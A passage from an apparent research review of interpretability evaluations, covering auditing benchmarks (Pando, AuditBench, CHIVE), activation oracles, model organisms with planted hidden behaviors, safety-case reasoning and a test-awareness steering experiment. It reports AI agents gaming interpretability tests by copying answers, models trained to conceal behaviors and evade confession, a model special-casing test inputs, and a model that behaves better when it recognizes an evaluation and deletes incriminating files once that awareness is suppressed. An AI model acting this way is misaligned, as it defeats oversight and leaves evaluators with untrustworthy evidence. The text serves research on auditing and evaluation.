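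The result is compatible with the finding by Arad and colleagues that latents with high input scores are poor for steering, because their input score is not a general measure of detection. It is high only if the words that activate a latent are the same words that its direction promotes. A latent that is active throughout a post about baseball, on words like "the" and "season", could get a low input score and still be an excellent detector of the topic. The split between input and output latents therefore doesn't show that detecting a concept conflicts with steering toward it, and Jørgensen and Hansen's latents are good evidence that the two don't conflict for common topics.

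*From Input to Output* reports a similar result. It uses an AI agent to describe both what activates a latent and what happens when researchers amplify it. An LLM judge then predicts from the description whether the latent will steer well. Averaged over all degrees of strictness, this selection scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter, so better descriptions made it easier to pick the latents that steer.

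### What a steering score would discard

A method can do well on common topics and still lose something elsewhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same latent from a model in many contexts and compared how the next-token scores changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. Some latents, which Hoang calls value-like, carry fixed information such as a fact. Others are pointer-like and contribute to an operation whose result depends on the context.

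For instance, a latent that helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text would promote "Mary" in one story and "Tom" in another. Steering with it would not produce any particular concept, so its AxBench score would be close to zero. Yet researchers would learn more about how the model computes its output from this latent than from one for baseball. Hoang concludes that a latent can be interpretable and causally important without providing a stable direction for steering.

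Arad and colleagues found something similar among the few latents with high scores for both input and output. One responds to the word "contact", and amplifying it makes the model write "lenses". This shows a little about how the model predicts text, but the researchers consider such latents less suitable for steering because they promote the words that follow a concept instead of the concept itself.

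Choosing latents by their steering scores could plausibly make the strong claim come true, because it would favor latents that push one topic into the text and discard those that carry out operations. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reports that the usual ways of selecting latents, including steering tests, don't generally separate abstract ideas from particular words. Nobody has yet measured how much structural information this selection loses.

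The damage would also depend on what researchers select. Picking a few latents for a task leaves the rest of the dictionary available to study. Training new SAEs to steer well might prevent the latents for operations from forming at all. Wang and colleagues suggest research on such training objectives, and researchers who pursue it should check what happens to the latents that don't steer.

### An automated search for interpretable models

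People can try only so many variants of a method. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to try them instead, by repeatedly rewriting a program and rerunning the tests. The agents designed small statistical models that predict a number from a table of data and print a text description of themselves, such as "y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1". They did not study language models.

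The agents had two goals, accurate prediction on 65 datasets and a high interpretability score. The score is the share of 43 development tests that GPT-4o passes after reading only the printed description of a model. GPT-4o might have to say what the model predicts when x0 is 2, which input matters most, or what value of x0 would give a prediction of 8.5. Singh and colleagues held out another 157 tests and told the agents not to write the answers into the descriptions.

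Some agents still gamed the development tests. Several of the 467 models scored high on these tests and much lower on the others, and the researchers often found answers to the development tests in the models' descriptions. The problem was worst with OpenAI's Codex at its highest effort setting. These models' higher scores did not reflect any gain in interpretability.

Most models improved. One called HingeEBM passed 71% of the tests the agents had not seen and predicted nearly as well as the most accurate existing model, which passed only 17%. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much worse. Ten of the new models also helped AI agents with 13 data-analysis problems, raising average grades by 8% to 73%.

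Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between scores on the two sets of tests. This figure overstates the correlation because they excluded the models with the largest drops. Still, 228 models remained, so the score measured something real in a large share of cases.

The tests may have missed a subtler problem, a mismatch between a model and its description. In eight of ten high-performing models that Singh and colleagues examined, the agents had designed the description separately from the model. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but predicts with a more complicated curve. A reader can answer most questions correctly from the slopes without learning that the curve bends. New tests of the same type would reveal the mismatch only if they included a point where the slope and the curve give different answers.

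Copying the answers was test gaming rather than a trade-off, because making a model more interpretable didn't require it. New tests exposed the copying, and Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions from the agents in future. The simplified descriptions are closer to the worry about interpretability benchmarks, because an agent can raise the score by making a description easier to use, even if it becomes a less complete account of the model.

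### Higher scores for the same explanations

An older case shows how far a score can diverge from its goal when someone deliberately tries to separate them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that highlight the words behind a model's decision. A common test is to delete the highlighted words and measure how much the model's confidence falls. If a model is 70% sure that a film review is positive, but only 40% sure without the highlighted words, the explanation gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.3. A larger fall is supposed to mean that the highlights include what the model relied on.

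Hsia and colleagues exploited the fact that reviews with missing words look different from ordinary ones. They trained a detector to recognize such reviews and ran it on each input before the model. Ordinary reviews went through to the model as usual. When the detector recognized a review without its highlighted words, the system reported zero confidence in the original answer. In the example, this would raise the score from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible.

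For one standard highlighting method, the average score on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The system still gave the same predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews, so the explanations had not improved. Even randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the best genuine method's score of 0.38 without the trick.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, because the change raises the score without advancing the goal. Hsia and colleagues built the attack to show that it was possible, so it isn't evidence that researchers had been cheating. They argue that a benchmark should withstand attempts to raise its score, because its purpose is to invite them. Efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, led to real advances in computer vision.

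Other researchers had proposed a stricter metric, EVAL-X, to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. It trains a separate model to predict the correct label from texts with random words missing, then measures how often this model is right when given only the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues achieved a high score on it using word counts from the training data. When the original model classified a review as positive, they highlighted the words in it that were most typical of positive reviews. With 100 words highlighted, the separate model was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model.

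These highlights give no information about the model beyond its behavior. Anyone who knows the model's answer and has the training texts can produce them without looking inside the model, and they would be the same for any other model that gave the same answer.

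## Tests of whether a tool adds anything to what behavior shows

A simple comparison would have shown that the highlights that beat EVAL-X add nothing to what the model's behavior reveals. Two observers would get the training texts and a record of the model's inputs and answers, and one would also get the highlights. Both would then predict the model's answers to new inputs. The highlights would not help, since both observers could work them out for themselves.

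Random baselines, such as SAEs with frozen parts, can show that a score depends on something the tool has learned, but not that the tool gives its user information missing from the transcript. Testing that requires a comparison with an observer who has the same transcript and no tool. If researchers chose tools by how much they improve on this observer's performance, a tool that only repeats the transcript would score zero.

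### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues, who built the Pando benchmark, proved that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), the limit introduced in the first section. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures in nats how much the tool's output reveals about the model's answer beyond the transcript, the new input and any explanation from the model.

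The proof follows the probability that an ideal observer gives to "yes":

1. If that probability is p, the observer picks the likelier answer and is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|.
2. The tool's output changes p to some other value q. Average accuracy can't rise by more than the average distance between p and q.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far a probability can move for a given amount of information. Averaging over all cases gives the bound.

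The actual gain in accuracy can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the transcript makes "yes" 90% likely, and the tool's output raises this to 100% half the time and lowers it to 80% the other half. The output carries about 0.075 nats of information, so the bound allows a gain of 19 percentage points. But the observer guesses "yes" in both cases, so the tool adds nothing.

The bound also applies to ideal observers, while the tests below use language models. A language model may overlook something in the transcript until a tool draws attention to it, so a measured gain does not prove that the tool supplied new information. The model may also fail to use what a good tool reveals, so a null result does not prove that the tool supplied nothing new.

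### Models that explain, hide or misreport their rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small chat model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input lists ten facts about a car, a film or a request that might violate a policy, and the rule uses one to four of them. A simple rule might be to recommend any car from 2010 or earlier.

A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their answers. Another third learned to give false reasons, taken from a different rule that uses none of the same facts. The rest learned to give answers without reasons.

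The observer sees ten inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it thinks the model follows, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. Some observers also get one extra source of information about the ten inputs:

- In the black-box version, the researchers begin the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let the model finish the sentence.
- Gradient methods calculate how much a small change in the words for each fact would shift the model between yes and no. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified form of this calculation.
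- The logit lens turns activations from the middle of the model directly into predictions of the next token.
- The SAE method lists the latents that matter most to the answer, with their descriptions.
- Circuit tracing follows influence through a chain of features similar to SAE latents.

The table shows the percentage of the 90 answers each observer predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column. The 90% intervals are about plus or minus two percentage points.

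| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as using any tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. The SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement in any column.

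The gradient methods may have gained partly by making up for the language model's weak reasoning. Zhong and colleagues also tested a program written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree, which takes a vote among the trees that fit the ten answers. It uses no tool and no language model, yet it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns. Where explanations were false, RelP beat it by only 0.2 points.

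A real auditor wouldn't know the form of the rule, so the program has an unfair advantage. RelP was also better at identifying which facts the rule uses. In the models without explanations, its F1 was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for the observer with only the transcript. Accuracy rose less because the observer also needs the exact thresholds, such as the year 2010.

### Why gradients helped and SAEs did not

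For 80 of the car models, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the score each tool gave a fact. A useful score should depend on whether the rule uses the fact. If a tool scores the car's brand highly whatever the rule, its score shows only that the text mentions a brand.

The logit lens came close to doing this. Differences between facts accounted for 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the rule used the fact accounted for only 2%. For RelP, the corresponding figures were 3% and 56%. For one way of ranking SAE latents, they were 33% and 0.2%. For the ranking in the table above, which used gradients to select latents, they were 0.5% and 0.1%, so its scores reflected neither which fact was being scored nor whether the rule used it.

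These SAEs may still describe Gemma correctly. Google DeepMind trained them on the ordinary model before Zhong and colleagues planted the rules with light fine-tuning, so the SAEs might have no latent for a rule about cars. The result still matters to an auditor who has only SAEs trained before the fine-tuning.

Gradients require access to the model's weights, but they measure something close to behavior, namely how the answer would change if the input were slightly different. An auditor who could ask many more questions might learn much the same thing from the answers. Consistent with this, RelP's lead over the transcript alone was about 10 points with three questions instead of ten, and it shrank as the number of questions rose toward 50. So even the best tool in Pando may mainly reduce the number of questions an auditor needs to ask.

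The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours on the car models without explanations, and it tried SAE latents but dropped them. The best variant scored 82.7% on those models, compared with 80.7% for RelP. It also scored higher than RelP on films and policy violations (80.6% to 79.2%) and on models with false explanations (79.5% to 78.7%). Most of these gains are within the margin of error, but they don't suggest that the agent was exploiting quirks of the cars.

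### Descriptions that restate the input

An SAE's list of latents is hard to read, so some researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these descriptions reveal anything that a reader could not work out from the input.

The study examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model while the model completes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Earlier researchers had tested both methods by taking activations from a text that names a country and asking questions such as which currency the country uses.

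As a control, Li and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the model the text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this control averaged 64% over six topics, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the control scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method extracts any information from the activations that a reader of the text couldn't supply.

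A describer that never sees the text might still recover it. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64%. A tool can pass a test by recovering the prompt, which the auditor already has, and answering from its own general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem the text-inversion confound.

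Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people to separate the two models' knowledge. When the biographies matched what a name suggests, LIT named a person's country correctly 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, LIT was right 3% of the time. With fantasy names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

In the reverse test, the researchers taught the fantasy biographies to the describer but not to the target. The describer should then have had nothing to report, but LIT answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, the describer seems to have been reporting its own knowledge as if it came from the target's activations.

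The failures on fantasy people are weaker evidence against the describers. In a related experiment, a probe trained directly on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% of the attributes right. The activations may not have contained much of this knowledge in a form that any simple tool could read.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counterexample. An activation oracle is a language model trained, much like LIT, to answer questions about activations, but on a more varied set of about a million examples. The paper tests it on models fine-tuned to play Taboo, which give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, and the secret word was not in the text. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

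Reconstructing the prompt can't explain this result, because the prompt doesn't contain the word. The oracle therefore provided information that was missing from the transcript, but an auditor could have drawn out some of that information with other prompts. The strongest black-box method had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret they tested.

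### Giving the tools to an investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured whether tools help an AI investigator that can question the model freely, whereas the observer in Pando gets ten fixed answers. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

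They planted each behavior in two ways, using conversations that show it or invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on evasive answers or KTO, which also penalizes confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right. With only a normal chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

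The best tools were black-box. They use another language model to write many varied prompts, run the target on all of them and return the results. These tools raised success to 58.0% by having the target continue raw text, 53.2% by having it write the user's next message, and 51.6% by starting its replies for it. Without the other model's prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

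The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and ordinary fine-tuning against confession, but made little difference on models trained with conversations and the same fine-tuning. When KTO replaced ordinary fine-tuning, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any setup.

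SAEs did make a large difference in some cases. One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, which the investigator discovered in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. With SAE latents that pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that relied on better prompting.

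This comparison favors black-box tools because the helper model gives the investigator far more of the target's behavior to read. The white-box tools analyze activations from 50 generic prompts that may never trigger the behavior. AuditBench therefore shows which tools help most in practice, but Zhong and colleagues point out that without a limit on questions, it can't isolate how much the internal information adds.

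Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some tools hurt investigations by producing misleading evidence. Steering a model toward honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and success dropped to 22.3%.

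### Behavior that nobody planted

In all these tests, researchers had given the models something to hide. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead studied behavior that arose on its own. Adam Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, so the negative results below don't come from a critic of the method.

The CHIVE pipeline runs a model on real user conversations, looks for unexpected behavior and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the results of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

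Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs. A claim is true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. A predictor reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to describe an activation in free text.

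These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predictor:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of calls didn't help, nor did an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

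The predictors did use the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one earlier run, Gemma had entered "xqc" as a video channel because it was the default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions of the activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore treated the name as a reference to a celebrity and wrongly lowered, from 0.56 to 0.32, its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter.

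Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behavior, but almost never said that one caused the other. An LLM judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of these clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding it to a prediction from the transcript raised that prediction's AUROC by only 0.001.

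Of all the results in these studies, that last figure comes closest to measuring redundancy directly. The clues contain information about the answer, but almost all of it is already in the transcript. The measurement covers only what an LLM judge counted as a clue, so it could miss subtler information in the descriptions.

The contrast with fine-tuned models has a plausible explanation. In Taboo, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the text, which is often the secret word. In CHIVE, something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, causes the behavior. An auditor would already expect the model to represent that name, and confirming that it does doesn't show how the name affects the behavior.

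The design also favors the transcript-only predictor. CHIVE can confirm a cause only if someone can remove it by editing the prompt, so every confirmed cause appears in the transcript. It could not confirm a hidden goal that affects a model's answers to every prompt. The predictors are also probably much better readers than the models they studied, which makes tools look more redundant than they might when auditors study a model as capable as themselves. Still, the transcript-only predictor was far from perfect, so a tool may have had room to help.

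Karvonen and colleagues also considered the argument that tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model did something strange. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the answers. The researchers described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts.

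The tool can still be useful, because someone still has to find out which of the three guesses is right. The researchers also knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But the result suggests that interpretability tools should get less credit for proposing an explanation than for helping to rule out the others.

The same kind of control can test whether a model has special access to information about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same data to predict how prompt edits would change Qwen's behavior. The two did equally well, and the result was similar when the models swapped roles. Other researchers had found a small advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task with the same two models, so the question remains open.

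### How the planted model affects the result

Model organisms, which are models with planted behavior, give researchers a known answer to check a tool against. But the way researchers plant the behavior can affect the results as much as the choice of tool. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines when discussing the military. They planted each quirk using seven different training methods, adjusted so that all versions showed it about equally often.

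The researchers also had a language model read each model's ordinary outputs, and they left out any model whose quirk it could identify. Among the remaining models, the success of activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens still varied greatly with the training method. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, tool and base model. SAEs produced too little valid signal to include in the main results.

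Researchers usually plant a quirk by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of it. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed the quirk into the preference data (pairs of better and worse responses) from the base model's original training, which is closer to how real models pick up bad habits. The quirk was often harder to detect with the tools in these models. The tools did much worse still on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's responses. If real misbehavior arises in a similar way, the usual tests overstate how well the tools work.

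Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for damage that could explain such differences. They found that the released Pando models without explanations had lost some of their ability to chat and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another, to retrain 80 of these models to follow the same rules. This preserved much more of the original behavior.

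The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Beyond what rule complexity explained, changes in four measures of damage accounted for 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, compared with 1% for the observer with only the transcript. Damage to the models may therefore explain part of the logit lens's failure in Pando. But this is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the lens would outperform the transcript alone on undamaged models.

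The retraining study also shows how noisy a single audit can be. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP observer five times on one model with a three-fact rule. It proposed a different rule almost every time, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Pando removes most of this noise by averaging over 240 models, but an auditor with one real model can't average across models.

The logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 19 models from the cake, food and submarine study. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that more realistic training often hides a quirk. A model can be realistic in its abilities but not in how it acquired the quirk, and these two kinds of realism may affect tools differently.

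Wang and colleagues then planted biases about race, gender or age in 163 medical models. A lens readout showed more signs of the race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but fewer signs of the gender bias in models with better chat quality. All three white-box tools helped an auditor find the race bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. So no simple correction for damage would make results from different planted models comparable.

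If researchers keep whichever tool does best on one set of planted models, they may be selecting tools that detect traces of one training method. Comparing tools with a tool-free observer does not prevent this form of Goodhart's law. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. Wang and colleagues recommend checking how closely a planted model resembles the original, but they note that people could over-optimize for those checks too.

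### What held-out behavior can't check

All these tests compare a tool with observed behavior, which is the transcript the observer has. Most then grade the observer's predictions of held-out behavior, which is what the model does on inputs the observer hasn't seen. A tool that improves these predictions does more than repeat the transcript. Predicting held-out behavior is therefore a stricter test than detecting a concept that anyone can read in the text, though the correct answers still come from the model's behavior.

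Even Pando's score for naming the right facts is based on behavior, because the planted rule specifies which facts change the answer, not how the network computes it. Zhong and colleagues say they don't assume the model contains anything like a decision tree. A tool that described the actual computation would get credit only to the extent that its description helped someone predict the yes-or-no answer.

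In the extreme case, a correct description gets no credit, as when a tool tells apart the two adding networks from the first section.

Random held-out tests can also miss a tool's value when the behavior it explains is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, and a tool has found the trigger. A test with 1,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including a case where the tool's information matters. Researchers can add the trigger to the test if they planted the behavior themselves, but with an ordinary model they would have to find it first.

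For some questions about a model, researchers can't run an experiment that would settle the answer. For example, auditors may want to know whether a model behaved well in a test because it recognized the test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues give this as a question that no clean edit to the prompt would settle. They argue that researchers should therefore test tools on similar questions with checkable answers. A tool's performance on those questions is some evidence of whether to trust it on the ones that can't be checked.

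The argument holds only if tools that succeed on checkable questions also succeed on uncheckable ones. So far, success hasn't carried over reliably even between kinds of checkable questions. Activation oracles recovered secret words from fine-tuned models but didn't help predict natural behavior, and white-box tools that helped on one training setup in AuditBench made results worse on others. A good result on models with planted behaviors is therefore weak evidence about whether a tool can find an unspoken motive in a real model. The null result in CHIVE is also weak evidence about such motives, since they may not be visible in the prompt at all.

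Researchers could also change the model's internals, such as by removing part of the adding network, and score observers on how well they predict the result. A list of correct sums would not be enough to predict that. CHIVE rules out tools that intervene on the model, because they could come close to running the experiment whose result observers must predict. A test could avoid this by having observers record their predictions before anyone makes the change. It would still miss structure that no experiment disturbs, but it would credit a tool for knowledge that no transcript of the intact model contains.

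## What selected methods are worth as a second line of evidence in a safety case

A tool that repeats what a model's transcripts show can still save an auditor time, but it does harm when a developer counts its results as separate evidence that the model is safe.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Confidence*, by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, describes the general form as reasoning from assumptions and evidence to a claim, held at a particular level of confidence. Some AI developers now publish documents that come close to safety cases, such as risk reports and system cards, which describe how they tested a new model.

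A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which is a known weakness of the behavioral evidence in safety cases. Evidence from activations is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the model writes or does.

### What a second argument adds

Engineers call a safety argument multi-legged if several separate lines of reasoning support the same claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant whose safety case used two legs to support a claim about how often the reactor protection system's software would fail when needed. Engineers had used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence the extra leg added.

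Their model gives each leg some evidence and an assumption. Let p be the chance that the assumption is false, and α the chance that the claim is false even though the assumption holds and the evidence came out well. If we pessimistically suppose that a false assumption makes the claim false, the doubt that remains is at most

α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 0.1, the total doubt is 0.19, so confidence is 81%. More evidence of the same kind lowers α, but the total doubt cannot fall below p, the probability that the assumption behind the evidence is false. For a language model, that assumption might be that the model acts the same way in tests as in real use. Running ten times as many test prompts does nothing to support that assumption.

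A second leg helps because the claim can still have support when one assumption is false. Let r be the chance that both assumptions are false. If two sound legs support the claim no better than one, the doubt is at most α(1 − r) + r. When the assumptions fail independently, r is 0.01 and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 0.05, confidence is 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%, the same as with one leg.

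Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is rarely believable. Someone who finds one assumption wrong has learned that they understand the system less well than they thought, which is a reason to doubt the other too. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that physicists remained overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century, despite having a worldwide community to check their work.

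Designing one leg of the argument around the known weaknesses of the other, an approach called forced diversity, may make a safety case stronger. However, a leg that relies less on assumptions usually needs more evidence.

### Two checks on one model

The same reasoning applies to a behavioral test and an internal check. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones pass the behavioral test, while 95% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones pass the internal check. In one scenario, the two results are independent once we know whether the model is sound. In the other, the internal check repeats the behavioral result in 80% of cases and works independently in the rest.

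| | Independent | Repeats behavior in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass both | 90.3% | 94.1% |
| Unsound models that pass both | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| Evidence in favor of soundness | 15 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

The behavioral test alone favors soundness by about 3.2 to 1. If 90% of models like this one are sound, that result lowers the chance that the model is unsound from 10% to 3.4%. A clear result from the repeating check adds very little, lowering the chance to 2.9%, while a clear result from the independent check lowers it to 0.7%.

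A tool's overall accuracy would barely indicate which scenario applies. The independent check clears 20% of all unsound models, and the repeating check clears 28%. In a trial with 50 unsound models, that would be 10 versus 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference is much larger among unsound models that have already passed the behavioral test, where the independent check clears 20% and the repeating check clears 84%.

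Dependence does not make a warning less informative. If a model passes the behavioral test and the internal check flags it, the two results favor unsoundness by about 5 to 1 in both scenarios, but the repeating check gives such warnings much less often. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a warning because the tool usually agrees with the behavioral test, but should be less reassured when the tool gives no warning.

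### How selection makes the checks agree

Choosing tools by their agreement with behavioral labels can create this dependence. Suppose a model misleads its user in 100 of 1,000 conversations. People who read the transcripts label 70 of those 100 as deceptive and the other 930 conversations as honest. One detector flags exactly the 70 labeled deceptive. Another flags 60 of those 70, plus 24 of the 30 that the readers missed.

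The detector that copies the labels gets a perfect score. The other scores 96.6%, because it has 10 real misses and the benchmark counts its 24 true discoveries as false alarms. A developer who keeps the top scorer has a tool that finds none of the cases the readers missed, and has rejected one that would have found 80% of them.

How often this happens depends on the candidate detectors, as in the earlier model of selection. If none of them can find the hidden cases, choosing by the labels loses nothing. The problem is also smaller when the labels come from something other than the transcript. Pando and AuditBench use faults that researchers planted, so a tool gets credit for finding a fault even when the model conceals it.

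Agreement with behavioral labels on easy cases is still a fair minimum test, since a detector that misses an obvious lie probably won't catch a subtle one. This reasoning holds if the labels on the easy cases are correct and researchers use them to set a minimum rather than to rank the tools. In the example, a minimum of 95% would keep both detectors, and researchers could then choose between them on harder cases. The reasoning also requires the hidden form of a behavior to resemble the visible form inside the model, which isn't guaranteed. Anthropic's researchers suspect that some of a model's internal directions relate to saying that it is in a test, and others to recognizing that it is in one. A tool chosen because it detects when a model says it is in a test could miss a model that recognizes the test without saying so.

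### What the Sonnet 4.5 experiment added

That suspicion comes from an experiment, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, in which Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and saw more misbehavior. The main test had 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without the suppression, Sonnet 4.5 never did the wrong thing, and in over 80% of the scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test.

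The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this awareness:

- Four were SAE latents, for things such as fake or fictional content, that had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training.
- Six were other SAE latents that they found informally, for example by looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test.
- Four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that announces a fictional scenario and one that announces a real scenario.

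They then steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors at every token, and in every case it mentioned tests less often. Steering away from some of the vectors also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, while steering with ten random SAE latents never led to any.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain even the best of 14 results. But the size of the effect may be overstated, because the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand "to maximize observable effects" while keeping the output coherent. The random latents are also a better control for the SAE vectors, which had the same length as them, than for the vectors from contrasting prompts, which the researchers scaled separately.

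The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The effect was largest on the honeypots, perhaps partly because they closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final model behaved well partly because it recognized tests, but that training had also improved its behavior in other ways.

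Sonnet 4.5 openly mentioned being tested in its transcripts. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates. The transcripts were enough to reveal this weakness in the behavioral test, and the internal experiment gave an idea of how much it mattered.

In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector representing being tested, the model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had influenced the refusal, though Anthropic notes that the steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning. Other evidence doesn't depend on steering. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, the four latents that had grown more active during training weakly predicted which responses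 would be misaligned, even among those that never mentioned a test.

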